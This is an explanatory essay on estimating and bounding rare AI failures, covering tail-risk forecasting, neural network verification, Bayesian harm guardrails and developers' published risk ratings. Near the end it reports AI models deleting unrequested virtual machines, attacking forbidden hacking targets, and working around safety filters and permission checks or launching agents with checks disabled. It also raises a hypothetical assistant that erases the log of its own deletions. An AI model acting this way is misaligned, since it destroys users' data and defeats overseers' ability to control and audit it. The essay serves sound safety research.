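Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast the highest probability of a behaviour among a much larger number of queries. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a model shows the behaviour in response to that query. Even if the behaviour never appears in a test of 1,000 queries, the test may show which queries had the highest elicitation probabilities.

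To use these numbers, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, gives conditions under which the upper tail of such scores has a simple form. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for ψ:

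ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Converting back to probabilities gives a scaling law,

−log p(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, every tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces −log p by the same factor. Suppose the line fitted to the file assistant's tests puts the one-in-100 probability at 10^-9 and the one-in-1,000 probability at 10^-6. In base 10, −log p has then fallen from 9 to 6, and each further tenfold increase in queries would multiply it by 2/3 again.

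| One query in | Exponent | Forecast probability of a deletion on that query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9 | 10^-9 |
| 1,000 | −6 | 10^-6 |
| 10,000 | −4 | 10^-4 |
| 100,000 | −2.67 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.78 | 0.017 |

In this example, none of the 1,000 test tasks had a deletion probability above about one in a million, but the forecast based on them is that some tasks in a large deployment will have a deletion probability above 1%.

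The developer first needs the elicitation probabilities, and estimating them by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by computing the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model but leaves out every other phrasing of the same answer. Importance sampling could cover those phrasings too, as they suggested.

The main experiment used 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. Tests of 100 to 1,000 queries were used to forecast the highest probability of the behaviour among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the result for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

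The average error was nevertheless 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts missed by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 on average. Most of these errors concerned very small probabilities, since the average absolute difference between the forecast and the true probability was below 0.02. They still matter to a developer who multiplies the forecast by a billion tasks.

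Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one harmful answer when each query gets one answer. This probability can be high even if no single query is very risky. Forecasts for up to 500,000 queries, based on tests of 1,000, had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. A smaller check used repeated sampling and counted any answer containing a key term as harmful. In that check, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

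The approach can also be useful for deterministic models. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which was a misaligned action such as seeking power. With greedy sampling, the model picks the misaligned option exactly when that option's probability exceeds 0.5. If the highest probability in a test is 0.3, the model has never picked the misaligned option, but the scores show how close it came. The researchers could then forecast how many of 100,000 system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) would push that probability over 0.5.

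The forecast depends on ten data points and on the assumptions that the line continues beyond them and that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even if the distributions match, a defect with its own trigger can stop the line from continuing. Suppose one task in a million contains a phrase that makes a deletion certain. A test of 1,000 tasks will almost certainly not include the phrase, and the scores of ordinary tasks are unaffected by it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as in the test. To forecast from 10,000 tests to a billion tasks, the developer would have to extrapolate by a factor of 100,000, about 100 times further than they did.

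### Estimating from the weights

Importance sampling has to produce examples of the behaviour, and sometimes nobody can find one. Wu and Hilton discuss SHA-256, a function that scrambles any text into 256 bits. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the function's output for its input is one particular string. No known method finds such an input in a practical amount of time. But the function's output looks like 256 tosses of a fair coin, so 2^-256, or about 10^-77, is a sensible estimate of the probability for a random input.

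A proposal from 2024 aims to estimate risks in trained models by similar reasoning. It comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a report by a nonprofit group that studies AI safety mathematically. A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The proposal treats the judge as a further set of layers, so that the last one outputs 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if not. The estimate then takes three steps:

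1. Describe the inputs by a probability distribution instead of a list of examples.
2. Calculate approximately how each layer transforms the distribution it receives.
3. Read off the probability that the last distribution gives to the output 1.

The simplest version models the activations at each layer as a normal distribution with the correct means, variances and correlations. Another version describes activations as sums of features that occur independently. If the behaviour requires 20 features at once and each is present on 1 input in 100, the estimate is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40.

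This number depends on the assumption that the features are independent. If all 20 respond to the same unusual folder name, the true probability is 1 in 100. The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how its method can miss such a dependence. The first layer of a small network computes a complicated yes-or-no property that is true for half of all inputs. The second layer computes the same property again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the probability of outputting 1 is 1. But the method no longer has the information about how the first result was computed, so it treats the two results as separate coin tosses and estimates 0.5.

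Keeping only activations that some real input could produce does not solve the problem. Suppose a function either outputs 0 on all N inputs or outputs 1 on exactly one of them, and we consider the two cases equally likely. A reasonable estimate for the share of inputs with output 1 is then 1/(2N). But a method that considers only real combinations of activations will answer 0 unless it finds the input that produces 1. The Alignment Research Center considered both problems fundamental flaws in working layer by layer, and admitted that its experiments had not outperformed importance sampling.

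Wu and Hilton tested a related method that also uses a model's internal values. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the activations, and uses that distribution to estimate the probability of outputs that did not occur in those runs. For example, if a token's score is on average 12 below the highest score, with a standard deviation of 2, the gap must shrink by six standard deviations for the token to rank first. A normal distribution gives this a probability of about 10^-9. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

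In 2025, the Alignment Research Center made outperforming random sampling its main goal, as *Competing with sampling* explains. It reached this goal for one kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network without the components that let a language model relate different parts of a text. The networks' weights were random, as they are before training.

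The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a new method that estimates the average output of such a network without running it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 values each, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. With about the computation needed for N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) with an error of less than 30%.

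The method does not yet work for trained networks. It starts from normal distributions and tracks only the simplest deviations from them, while training can make much more specific deviations important. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that reasoning from the weights can match any other estimation method if one also knows how training selected the weights. This is still far off. For one 432-parameter model in *AlgZoo*, the Center's collection of tiny trained models, it would regard even matching random sampling as a major research breakthrough, and a file assistant would have billions of parameters.

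No fast method is likely to give accurate estimates for every network, because the general problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. The Alignment Research Center hopes for estimates good enough to show whether a model would deliberately cause a catastrophe, which would not require an exact rate for accidental failures.

### Errors in the judge

All these methods estimate how often the judge reports the behaviour. If p is the true failure rate, m the share of real failures that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly reports, then

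reported rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose the file assistant makes unrequested deletions on 1 task in 100 million, and the judge wrongly reports 1 harmless task in 10,000. The reported rate is about 1 in 10,000, and it would be almost the same if the assistant never deleted anything. Importance sampling can estimate the reported rate very precisely without bringing it closer to the true rate. The developer can have people check the reported answers, but after weighting, only about 1 in 10,000 of them would be a real deletion.

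A program can detect deleted files with very few errors by comparing the disk before and after a task. Deciding whether the user asked for a deletion is harder, because requests can be vague. A judge model may miss failures, and the Alignment Research Center warns that a capable model might be able to identify harmful actions that its judge cannot recognise. An estimate based on that judge would be too low however many samples the developer took.

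### The choice and wording of inputs

An estimate for one request is little help in predicting the failure rate unless the developer also knows which requests users will send. Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts by turning random numbers into tokens, and describe the resulting probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates for real use. When they change the distribution of prompts, the estimates change substantially. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes replaying past conversations, which gives more realistic inputs, but Eshra and colleagues note that this method cannot estimate the probability of sufficiently rare events.

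Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models into answering. Even small changes in wording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 9.3 × 10^-7 to 0.19 in the most harmful version. For another request, to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.0 to 0.14. The highest of 25 estimates could be high partly by luck, but when the researchers sampled directly from the models on the riskiest versions, they found harmful answers after fewer attempts.

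The estimator returns 0 whenever none of the sampled answers is harmful, as ordinary tests do, so the 0.0 does not mean that the probability is zero. If users sent that request and each of its 25 rewrites equally often, the average probability of a harmful answer would be at least 0.14/26, or about 0.5%, even though the estimate for the original wording was 0.

The researchers also used their estimates to forecast the worst probability on new queries. They randomly chose 30% of the 7,725 rewrites as a test set and predicted the results for the rest fairly accurately. However, a random split puts versions of the same request in both parts, which makes the task easier than forecasting for requests on new subjects.

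The developer of the file assistant would therefore have to estimate the probability of a deletion for many tasks and many wordings of each, sampled about as often as users will choose them. If one wording in a million makes a deletion almost certain, a sample of 10,000 wordings will probably not include any like it, however precisely the developer measures the probability for each wording in the sample.

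## Can a proof or a built-in restriction bring the probability to 0?

A proof or a built-in restriction can bring the probability of a particular output to exactly 0 for every input, including rare wordings that a sample would miss. But neither justifies assigning a credence of exactly 0 to users losing files, because both rely on a description of the assistant and its computer that may be wrong or incomplete.

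### Proofs about a neural network

*Neural network verification* is the attempt to prove that a network's output meets a given condition for every input in a specified set. A *verifier* is a program that searches for such a proof or for a *counterexample*, an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. If the verifier runs out of time before finding either, the question stays open.

Suppose a tiny network decides whether the file assistant deletes a folder. Its input x is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the folder's age. Two neurons compute

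h_1 = max(0, x) and h_2 = max(0, x − 0.5),

and the output is y = h_1 − 2h_2. The assistant deletes the folder if y is above 0.8. The developer wants to prove that this never happens for any x from 0 to 1.

The simplest method carries a range of values through each layer. If x lies between 0 and 1, then h_1 lies between 0 and 1 and h_2 between 0 and 0.5, so the output is at most 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This bound is above 0.8, so it can't rule out an output above 0.8. An output of 1 would require x = 1 at the first neuron and x ≤ 0.5 at the second, which is impossible because both neurons receive the same x. The method doesn't account for this because it bounds each neuron separately.

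Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges solves the problem:

| Range of x | Highest h_1 | Lowest h_2 | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

All three bounds are below 0.8, so the network never deletes the folder. These three short calculations cover every x in the range, more than a billion numbers in the usual 32-bit format. If the assistant deleted folders whenever y was above 0.4, x = 0.5 would be a counterexample, because it gives y = 0.5.

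Better verifiers need fewer splits because they track how the neurons' values depend on the input. For x above 0.5, y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which is at most 0.5, so one split is enough. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how a verifier called CORA tracks this dependence with *zonotopes*, geometric shapes that represent how several values vary together. A layer that only multiplies and adds turns one zonotope exactly into another. For other steps, such as max(0, x), CORA uses a straight-line approximation and adds an interval wide enough to contain the error.

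### The largest networks and the properties proved

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 results, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, cover 13 tools. A tool called α,β-CROWN won in both years. In the main part of the 2026 competition it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. These are some of its results:

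| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Paraphrases of a sentence get the right class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable for a range of positions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image leave its class the same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
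| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values leave the class the same | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGGNet-16 was the largest network in the 2026 competition and was also included in 2025. Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than VGGNet-16 because they contain more kinds of non-linear steps. The vision-transformer problems use deliberately shallow and narrow networks. A file assistant with 8 billion weights would be about 100,000 times as large as those vision transformers.

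Most of the competition's properties concern small changes to one known input. Others require that the output stay in a given range, that a larger input produce a larger output, or that a controller keep a drone stable. None resembles "does not delete a file unless the user asked for it", which depends on what a request means.

The sentence classifiers come closest to this, but their proofs do not cover meaning either. The designers took a sentence, generated paraphrases of it, and used a separate language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contains these lists and proved that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in it. The proof does not cover a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box, and it does not check the model that produced the numbers.

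*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports end-to-end verification of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The verification covers changes of 0.001 to 0.002 to the numbers that represent each token. By the paper's calibration, these changes are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the verified set contains only one prompt that a user could type. The result also depends on an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety. The paper also gives a purely mathematical bound for this term, but in a small test model the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of that bound, so a proof using the bound would be much harder to obtain.

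Local proofs of this kind would make each test more informative, but the developer would still need statistics. Suppose the developer draws 10,000 tasks from real use and proves for each that no similar wording leads to a deletion. The next user's task may still lie outside all 10,000 neighbourhoods. By the 3/n bound, up to 3 in every 10,000 real tasks could have neighbourhoods in which some wording leads to a deletion.

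### Hard and undecidable questions

A verifier that splits a problem into cases may have to consider two cases for each neuron, one where it outputs 0 and one where it does not. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons, so there are up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verification is *NP-hard*, which means that a method that solved every verification problem quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

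For one of the competition's sets of test problems, the designer translates logical formulas into small networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables makes its formula true. A verifier that was always fast could therefore settle any such formula, including those that nobody can settle quickly today.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so the network a developer wants to verify may be easier. Four tools solved all 100 of these formula problems, which have up to 100 variables. Some of the collision-avoidance problems originally took days, but three tools now solve all of them in under two minutes each. For large networks, however, verifiers usually have to be *incomplete*, meaning that they leave some questions unanswered. They are still meant to be *sound*, meaning that they never claim to have proved something false.

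Some questions about programs are harder still. They are *undecidable*, which means that no method can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that it is undecidable whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. These results rule out a general method that works for all programs, but they don't rule out proving something about the behaviour of a particular AI model.

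These results do not apply to a model whose inputs and outputs have a maximum length. Such a model has finitely many inputs and every run ends, so trying every input would answer any question about its outputs. But there are too many inputs to try, about 10^5,000 in the earlier example.

But if agents can keep writing notes to an unlimited memory, no method can predict deletions for all of them and all possible notes. Suppose the notes tell the file assistant to carry out a program step by step and delete a file when the program stops. If the assistant follows its notes faithfully, it deletes the file if and only if the program stops. A method that could predict deletions in all such cases would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible.

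A developer can still prove some things about a particular agent. If the software around the model cannot delete or change files, no notes, however long, can make the assistant do so. A verifier that is allowed to leave some questions unanswered also avoids the problem. So does a limit on the number of steps, since the developer can run a deterministic agent from a given starting point for a million steps and see what happens. Real computers also have finite memory, so an agent in a closed system must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. This does not help in practice, because a one-terabyte disk alone has 2^(8 × 10^12) possible states.

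From a fixed starting point, a deterministic agent either deletes a file at some step or never does, so its chance of deleting one is 0 or 1 even if the question is undecidable. Running it long enough will reveal a deletion if there is one, but if there is none, there may be no proof of that from the accepted axioms. In that case, by the non-dogmatism property, a logical inductor's probability for a deletion would stay above 0 forever.

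### Masked tokens and missing tools

Instead of searching for a proof, a developer can make an action unavailable. One way is to *mask* a token, which means setting its logit to minus infinity before the softmax. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the model then picks that token with probability exactly 0, whatever its weights, input or temperature. In the customer-support example at a temperature of 1, masking "deny request" lowers its probability from 0.019 to 0. The software divides the other three probabilities by 0.981 so that they sum to 1, which gives 0.649, 0.206 and 0.145.

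This 0 applies only to the masked token. If "delete" is masked as a single token, the model may still be able to write the word as "del" followed by "ete". Checking the finished command, or leaving the delete tool out of the software, is safer because a delete command then has no effect, however the model spells it.

But users care about their files, and an assistant without a delete tool can still destroy a file. It can overwrite the file with an empty one, move it to a temporary folder that the computer clears at the next restart, or write a script that deletes the file when the user runs it. If the assistant can use a general command line, removing the delete tool achieves very little, because a one-line command can delete the file.

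The earlier assistant writes a delete command with probability 10^-6 and overwrites a file with an empty one with probability 9 × 10^-6. Removing the delete tool lowers the probability of losing a file from 10^-5 to 9 × 10^-6 at best. If the assistant overwrites the file in half the cases where it would have deleted it, the probability is 9.5 × 10^-6. The developer can correctly say that the probability of a delete command taking effect is 0, but the risk of losing a file is nearly the same as before.

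Preventing the loss of file contents works better than restricting particular commands. The operating system can let the assistant create new files but not change or remove existing ones, or it can keep every earlier version of a file where the assistant cannot reach it. Either measure protects against deletion, overwriting and any other loss caused through the assistant's own account. A script that the user runs later is still a risk if it runs with the user's permissions.

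These restrictions also block things users want. In the incident at OpenAI described earlier, the user had asked the model to delete three virtual machines, so the model needed to be able to delete virtual machines. A program that checked the names in each delete command against those the user had authorised would have stopped it from deleting the other three. Such a program wouldn't work for requests like "tidy up this folder", because the user doesn't name what can be deleted.

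### What a proof assumes

Suppose the developer has a proof that the assistant never deletes a file without being asked. The proof is about an abstract program, a specification that defines "deletes a file without being asked", and a model of the world the program runs in. A user can still lose a file if any of these three differs from reality.

The abstract program usually calculates with exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Suppose that the assistant deletes a file if it calculates 1,000 + 4 + 4 to be more than 1,009. The exact sum is 1,008, so we can correctly prove in exact arithmetic that the assistant won't delete the file. But if the earlier computer that keeps three digits adds the two fours first, it rounds the total to 1,010 and deletes the file.

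Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, efficiently found inputs for which a complete verifier's claims about a trained network were false because of rounding. They also designed a network that caused an incomplete verifier to produce a wrong result.

A verifier that allows for rounding can still be wrong about the deployed network, which can round differently. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish a correct bound on the exact output from a correct bound on the output that the deployed computer produces. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. They designed the networks to cause such errors, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training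 would produce one. But the conditions the networks exploit are common, since the order of addition on a busy server can change with the number of other users.

The competition's organisers also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they stopped accepting counterexamples with inputs outside the exact set. They also stopped letting a counterexample overturn another tool's proof if its output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10^-4. Ladner and colleagues concede that very close cases can still depend on details of the computation.

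A specification can be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. If it defines deletion as calling the operating system's delete function, an assistant that empties every file still satisfies it. The model of the world might also leave out a backup program that removes its copy of a file when the assistant renames the original, or a hardware fault that changes one of the weights.

### The credence after a proof

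Let A be the statement that the assistant deletes at least one file unasked during deployment. The developer can split the probability of A into two cases:

P(A) = P(A | assumptions hold) × P(assumptions hold) + P(A | they fail) × P(they fail).

The proof makes the first conditional probability 0. If the developer gives a probability of 10^-3 to a failed assumption, and of 0.1 to a deletion in that case, then

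P(A) = 0 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 10^-4.

Cromwell's rule allows a probability of 0 for a deletion by the abstract program, because the proof shows that such a deletion is logically impossible. Whether a deletion happens on a user's computer is an empirical question, so its probability stays above 0.

A risk of 1 in 10,000 for the whole deployment is still far lower than 10,000 clean tests could support. With more tasks, the 0.1 may rise towards 1, but P(A) cannot exceed the 10^-3 probability of a failed assumption, however many tasks there are, just as the probability of perfection limits the risk for ordinary software. Replacing a proven 10^-12 with a proven 0 would leave the result at about 10^-4, so the developer should put any further effort into the assumptions.

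The 10^-3 is the hard part to justify. The competition gives some idea of how often verifiers are wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 problems, and 94 for NeuralSAT, which solved 2,637. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one. One tool had 955, largely because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

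These counts can miss false proofs, because the organisers normally detect one only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. But the designers of the problem set had removed most of the images they could find counterexamples for, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. The result therefore does not show whether ACT's additional proofs are correct.

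A developer can reduce this part of the risk by having the verifier write its proof in a form that a smaller, simpler program can check. The organisers would like to require such proofs eventually, which would make it less important who wrote the verifier. Two researchers, for example, had an AI model write the code for the tool that came second in 2026, over two months. Tests are still useful after a proof, because a single unrequested deletion would show that some assumption is false.

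### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research programme called *guaranteed safe AI*, which aims for proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) summarise its three components in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* A *world model* describes how actions lead to outcomes, a *safety specification* defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a *verifier* checks whether the system's actions could violate the specification. For the file assistant, the world model would have to include the disk, the other programs on the computer and what users mean by their requests.

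*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five fields combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the remaining risks. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI, but they point out that engineers can derive such guarantees from a design whose parts they understand, and training produces a model without such a design. They therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can verify.

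Andrew Dickson objected to the programme in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs give strong guarantees only about systems of symbols with completely specified rules. Physics, chemistry and biology have no such complete set of rules. Even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove that an AI system's actions in the real world will be harmless.

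One reply is that a guarantee does not have to be certain. The programme allows a world model that spreads probability over several hypotheses, and a guarantee such as "The probability of harm is at most one in a million". This answers the complaint that nobody knows the exact rules, but the bound is only as reliable as the world model. If there is a 1% probability that the world model leaves out something important, and a 10% probability of harm in that case, the risk is about one in a thousand, even if the proven bound is one in a million.

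Another reply is to prove a narrower claim. Proving that an operating system refuses write access to a folder does not require a model of biology, because people designed the operating system and wrote down its rules. Dickson's objection has little force against this kind of guarantee, but much more against a guarantee that an assistant's medical advice will not hurt anyone, since that depends on the patient's body and on what the patient does with the advice.

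### Bounds on harm when the true theory is unknown

Bengio and colleagues study how a verifier could work when nobody knows which world model is correct. They call each candidate a *theory* and use Bayes' theorem to calculate its posterior probability from the data so far. Each theory assigns a probability of harm to a proposed action. Before each action, a guardrail would calculate an upper bound on the probability of harm and refuse the action if the bound is too high.

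Suppose the file assistant wants to delete a folder that looks temporary, and there are three theories about it.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contains only temporary files | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| It contains some of the user's work | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| It is the user's home folder | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The sum of the products, 0.037, is the ordinary Bayesian probability of harm. The highest harm probability under any theory, 0.9, would be a safe upper bound, but a guardrail that always used the worst theory would block almost everything. Bengio and colleagues instead use the harm probability under the theory with the highest product, which here is the second theory, so the bound is 0.3. A guardrail with a limit of 0.1 would block the deletion, even though the ordinary probability is below that limit.

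The bound is correct whenever the true theory's posterior is at least as high as the chosen theory's. The chosen theory is by definition the one with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, so if its posterior is no higher than the true theory's, its harm probability must be at least as high. If the folder in the example is the user's home folder, this condition fails, and the bound of 0.3 is well below the true probability of 0.9.

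Bengio and colleagues prove that if the observations are independent draws from the same distribution, and the theories form a finite or countable list, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1. With enough data, the condition is therefore met, and the bound remains correct from then on. The theorem does not specify when this happens, so a developer cannot use it to tell whether today's bound is valid. For data that are not independent, Bengio and colleagues derive other bounds, which hold only with a stated probability.

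All of this requires a prior above 0 for the true theory. If the list leaves out the possibility that the folder is the user's home folder, that possibility has a prior of 0, and no data can raise it. The posterior will then concentrate on the listed theories that fit the data best. These may predict ordinary tasks almost perfectly and still be wrong about the rare ones that cause harm. A smooth prior over a continuous range of theories also fails this requirement, because it gives each single theory a probability of 0.

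The bounds also apply to one action at a time. If each task involves one risky action, keeping the risk of at least one harmful deletion in a billion tasks to 1% would require the guardrail to limit each action's probability of harm to about 10^-11. The theories' predictions would have to be accurate at that level, and the guardrail would need reliable data about harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent might reach a state in which harm has occurred but the record shows none, as a file assistant could by deleting the log of its own deletions.

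## What do developers and regulators state before deployment?

AI developers describe the most serious risks in words and give numbers mainly for lesser misbehaviour that they can count. Anthropic's overall risk ratings, published in 2026, and OpenAI's decision about the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra include no probabilities. Aviation regulators also use words such as "remote", but they define each one by a range of probabilities.

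### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, and separate risk reports. Its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 rated the overall risk of sabotage as "Very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means a model using its access inside a powerful organisation to, for example, influence decisions or plant security flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, rated the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives Claude Fable 5 the same "very low" rating.

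Anthropic's August risk report raised the company's risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low" and attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the incidents.

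These ratings rank the risks but don't show how large any of them is. If a risk doubles with each of five new models, it becomes 32 times as high. A developer could call it "very low, but higher than before" each time, because "very low" has no stated upper limit. The ratings also have no stated scope, so a reader cannot tell whether "low" refers to the risk over a year, over the lifetime of one model or across all its users.

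The reasoning behind the ratings resembles a Bayesian argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) begins its case about sabotage with "prior expectations", which come from experience with earlier models and from what training rewards, and then considers the results of alignment tests.

Anthropic has since corrected its published rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the February assessment had not considered the platforms on which contractors chat with the models. Anthropic thinks this gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it now considers it more likely than before that similar problems exist. A rating needs a date because the credence it expresses can change even when no harm has occurred.

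For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, the threshold at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. That wording is consistent with a credence of 5% that the model has crossed the threshold, and also with one of 45%. The threshold also concerns what the model could do for someone who wanted such a weapon, while how often it will help depends on its safeguards and on who asks.

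### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, which was then unreleased. According to OpenAI's September update on Astra, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI based its assessment on benchmarks and expert judgement.

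Taken literally, "cannot rule out" fits any credence above 0. Under Cromwell's rule, every empirical claim should have a credence above 0, so the phrase is informative only if it means a credence above some higher threshold, which OpenAI did not state. OpenAI still acted on the statement by restricting network and tool access for its more capable models and pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements.

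Less than a month later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra meets the threshold. The August warning correctly raised that possibility, but nobody can score it because "cannot rule out" is consistent with a credence of either 0.95 or 0.05. Under the logarithmic rule, the first would have earned a penalty of 0.05 and the second a penalty of 3.0.

Some risks arise before a model is released, and a statement that covers only the period after release leaves them out. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Employees saw new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access. In August, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*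 (2026) that it was strengthening safeguards at all stages of training.

### Where developers give numbers

Developers give numbers for behaviour they can count. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with the new model, using simulated tools. A monitoring model rated the severity of the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, a rate of 0.063%, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

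If the 34 events were independent, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 0.043% to 0.088%. At 0.063%, a billion tasks would produce about 630,000 flags. But OpenAI presents the result as a signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety for outside users, whose tasks differ. The simulation was also imperfect. A judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

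The system card also reports that Astra took a destructive action in 0.0% of cases in simulated workplaces, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not give the number of runs behind these percentages, so a reader cannot apply the 3/n bound to them. Astra's rate of disrupting a service was 0.0% in the basic test but 0.3% when the model also had instructions about when to ask for confirmation.

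How often Astra attacked forbidden targets in two tests depended heavily on the set-up. OpenAI gave it very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target. Astra never attacked that target. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, simulated hacking problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra acted maliciously against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it more clearly. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might attack real targets at a different rate. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

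Anthropic's September system card also gives a frequency. While monitoring internal use, the company found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started other agents with the checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A rate just below that limit would produce almost 100,000 cases in a billion completions.

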